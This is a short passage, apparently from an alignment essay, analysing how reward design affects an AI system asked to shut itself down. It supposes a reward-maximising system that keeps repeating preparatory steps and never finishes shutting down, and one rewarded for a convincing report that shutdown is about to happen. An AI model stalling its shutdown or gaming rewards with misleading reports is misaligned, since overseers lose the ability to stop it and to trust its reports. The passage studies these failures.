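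In the shutdown case, a system that maximises total reward could keep repeating the steps towards turning itself off and never finish. A myopic system would take the last step if the overseer scored that step above another round of preparation. If the developer rewarded only a completed shutdown, the system would earn nothing for preparing, but the developer would have to reward the shutdown itself and not a convincing report that it was about to happen.
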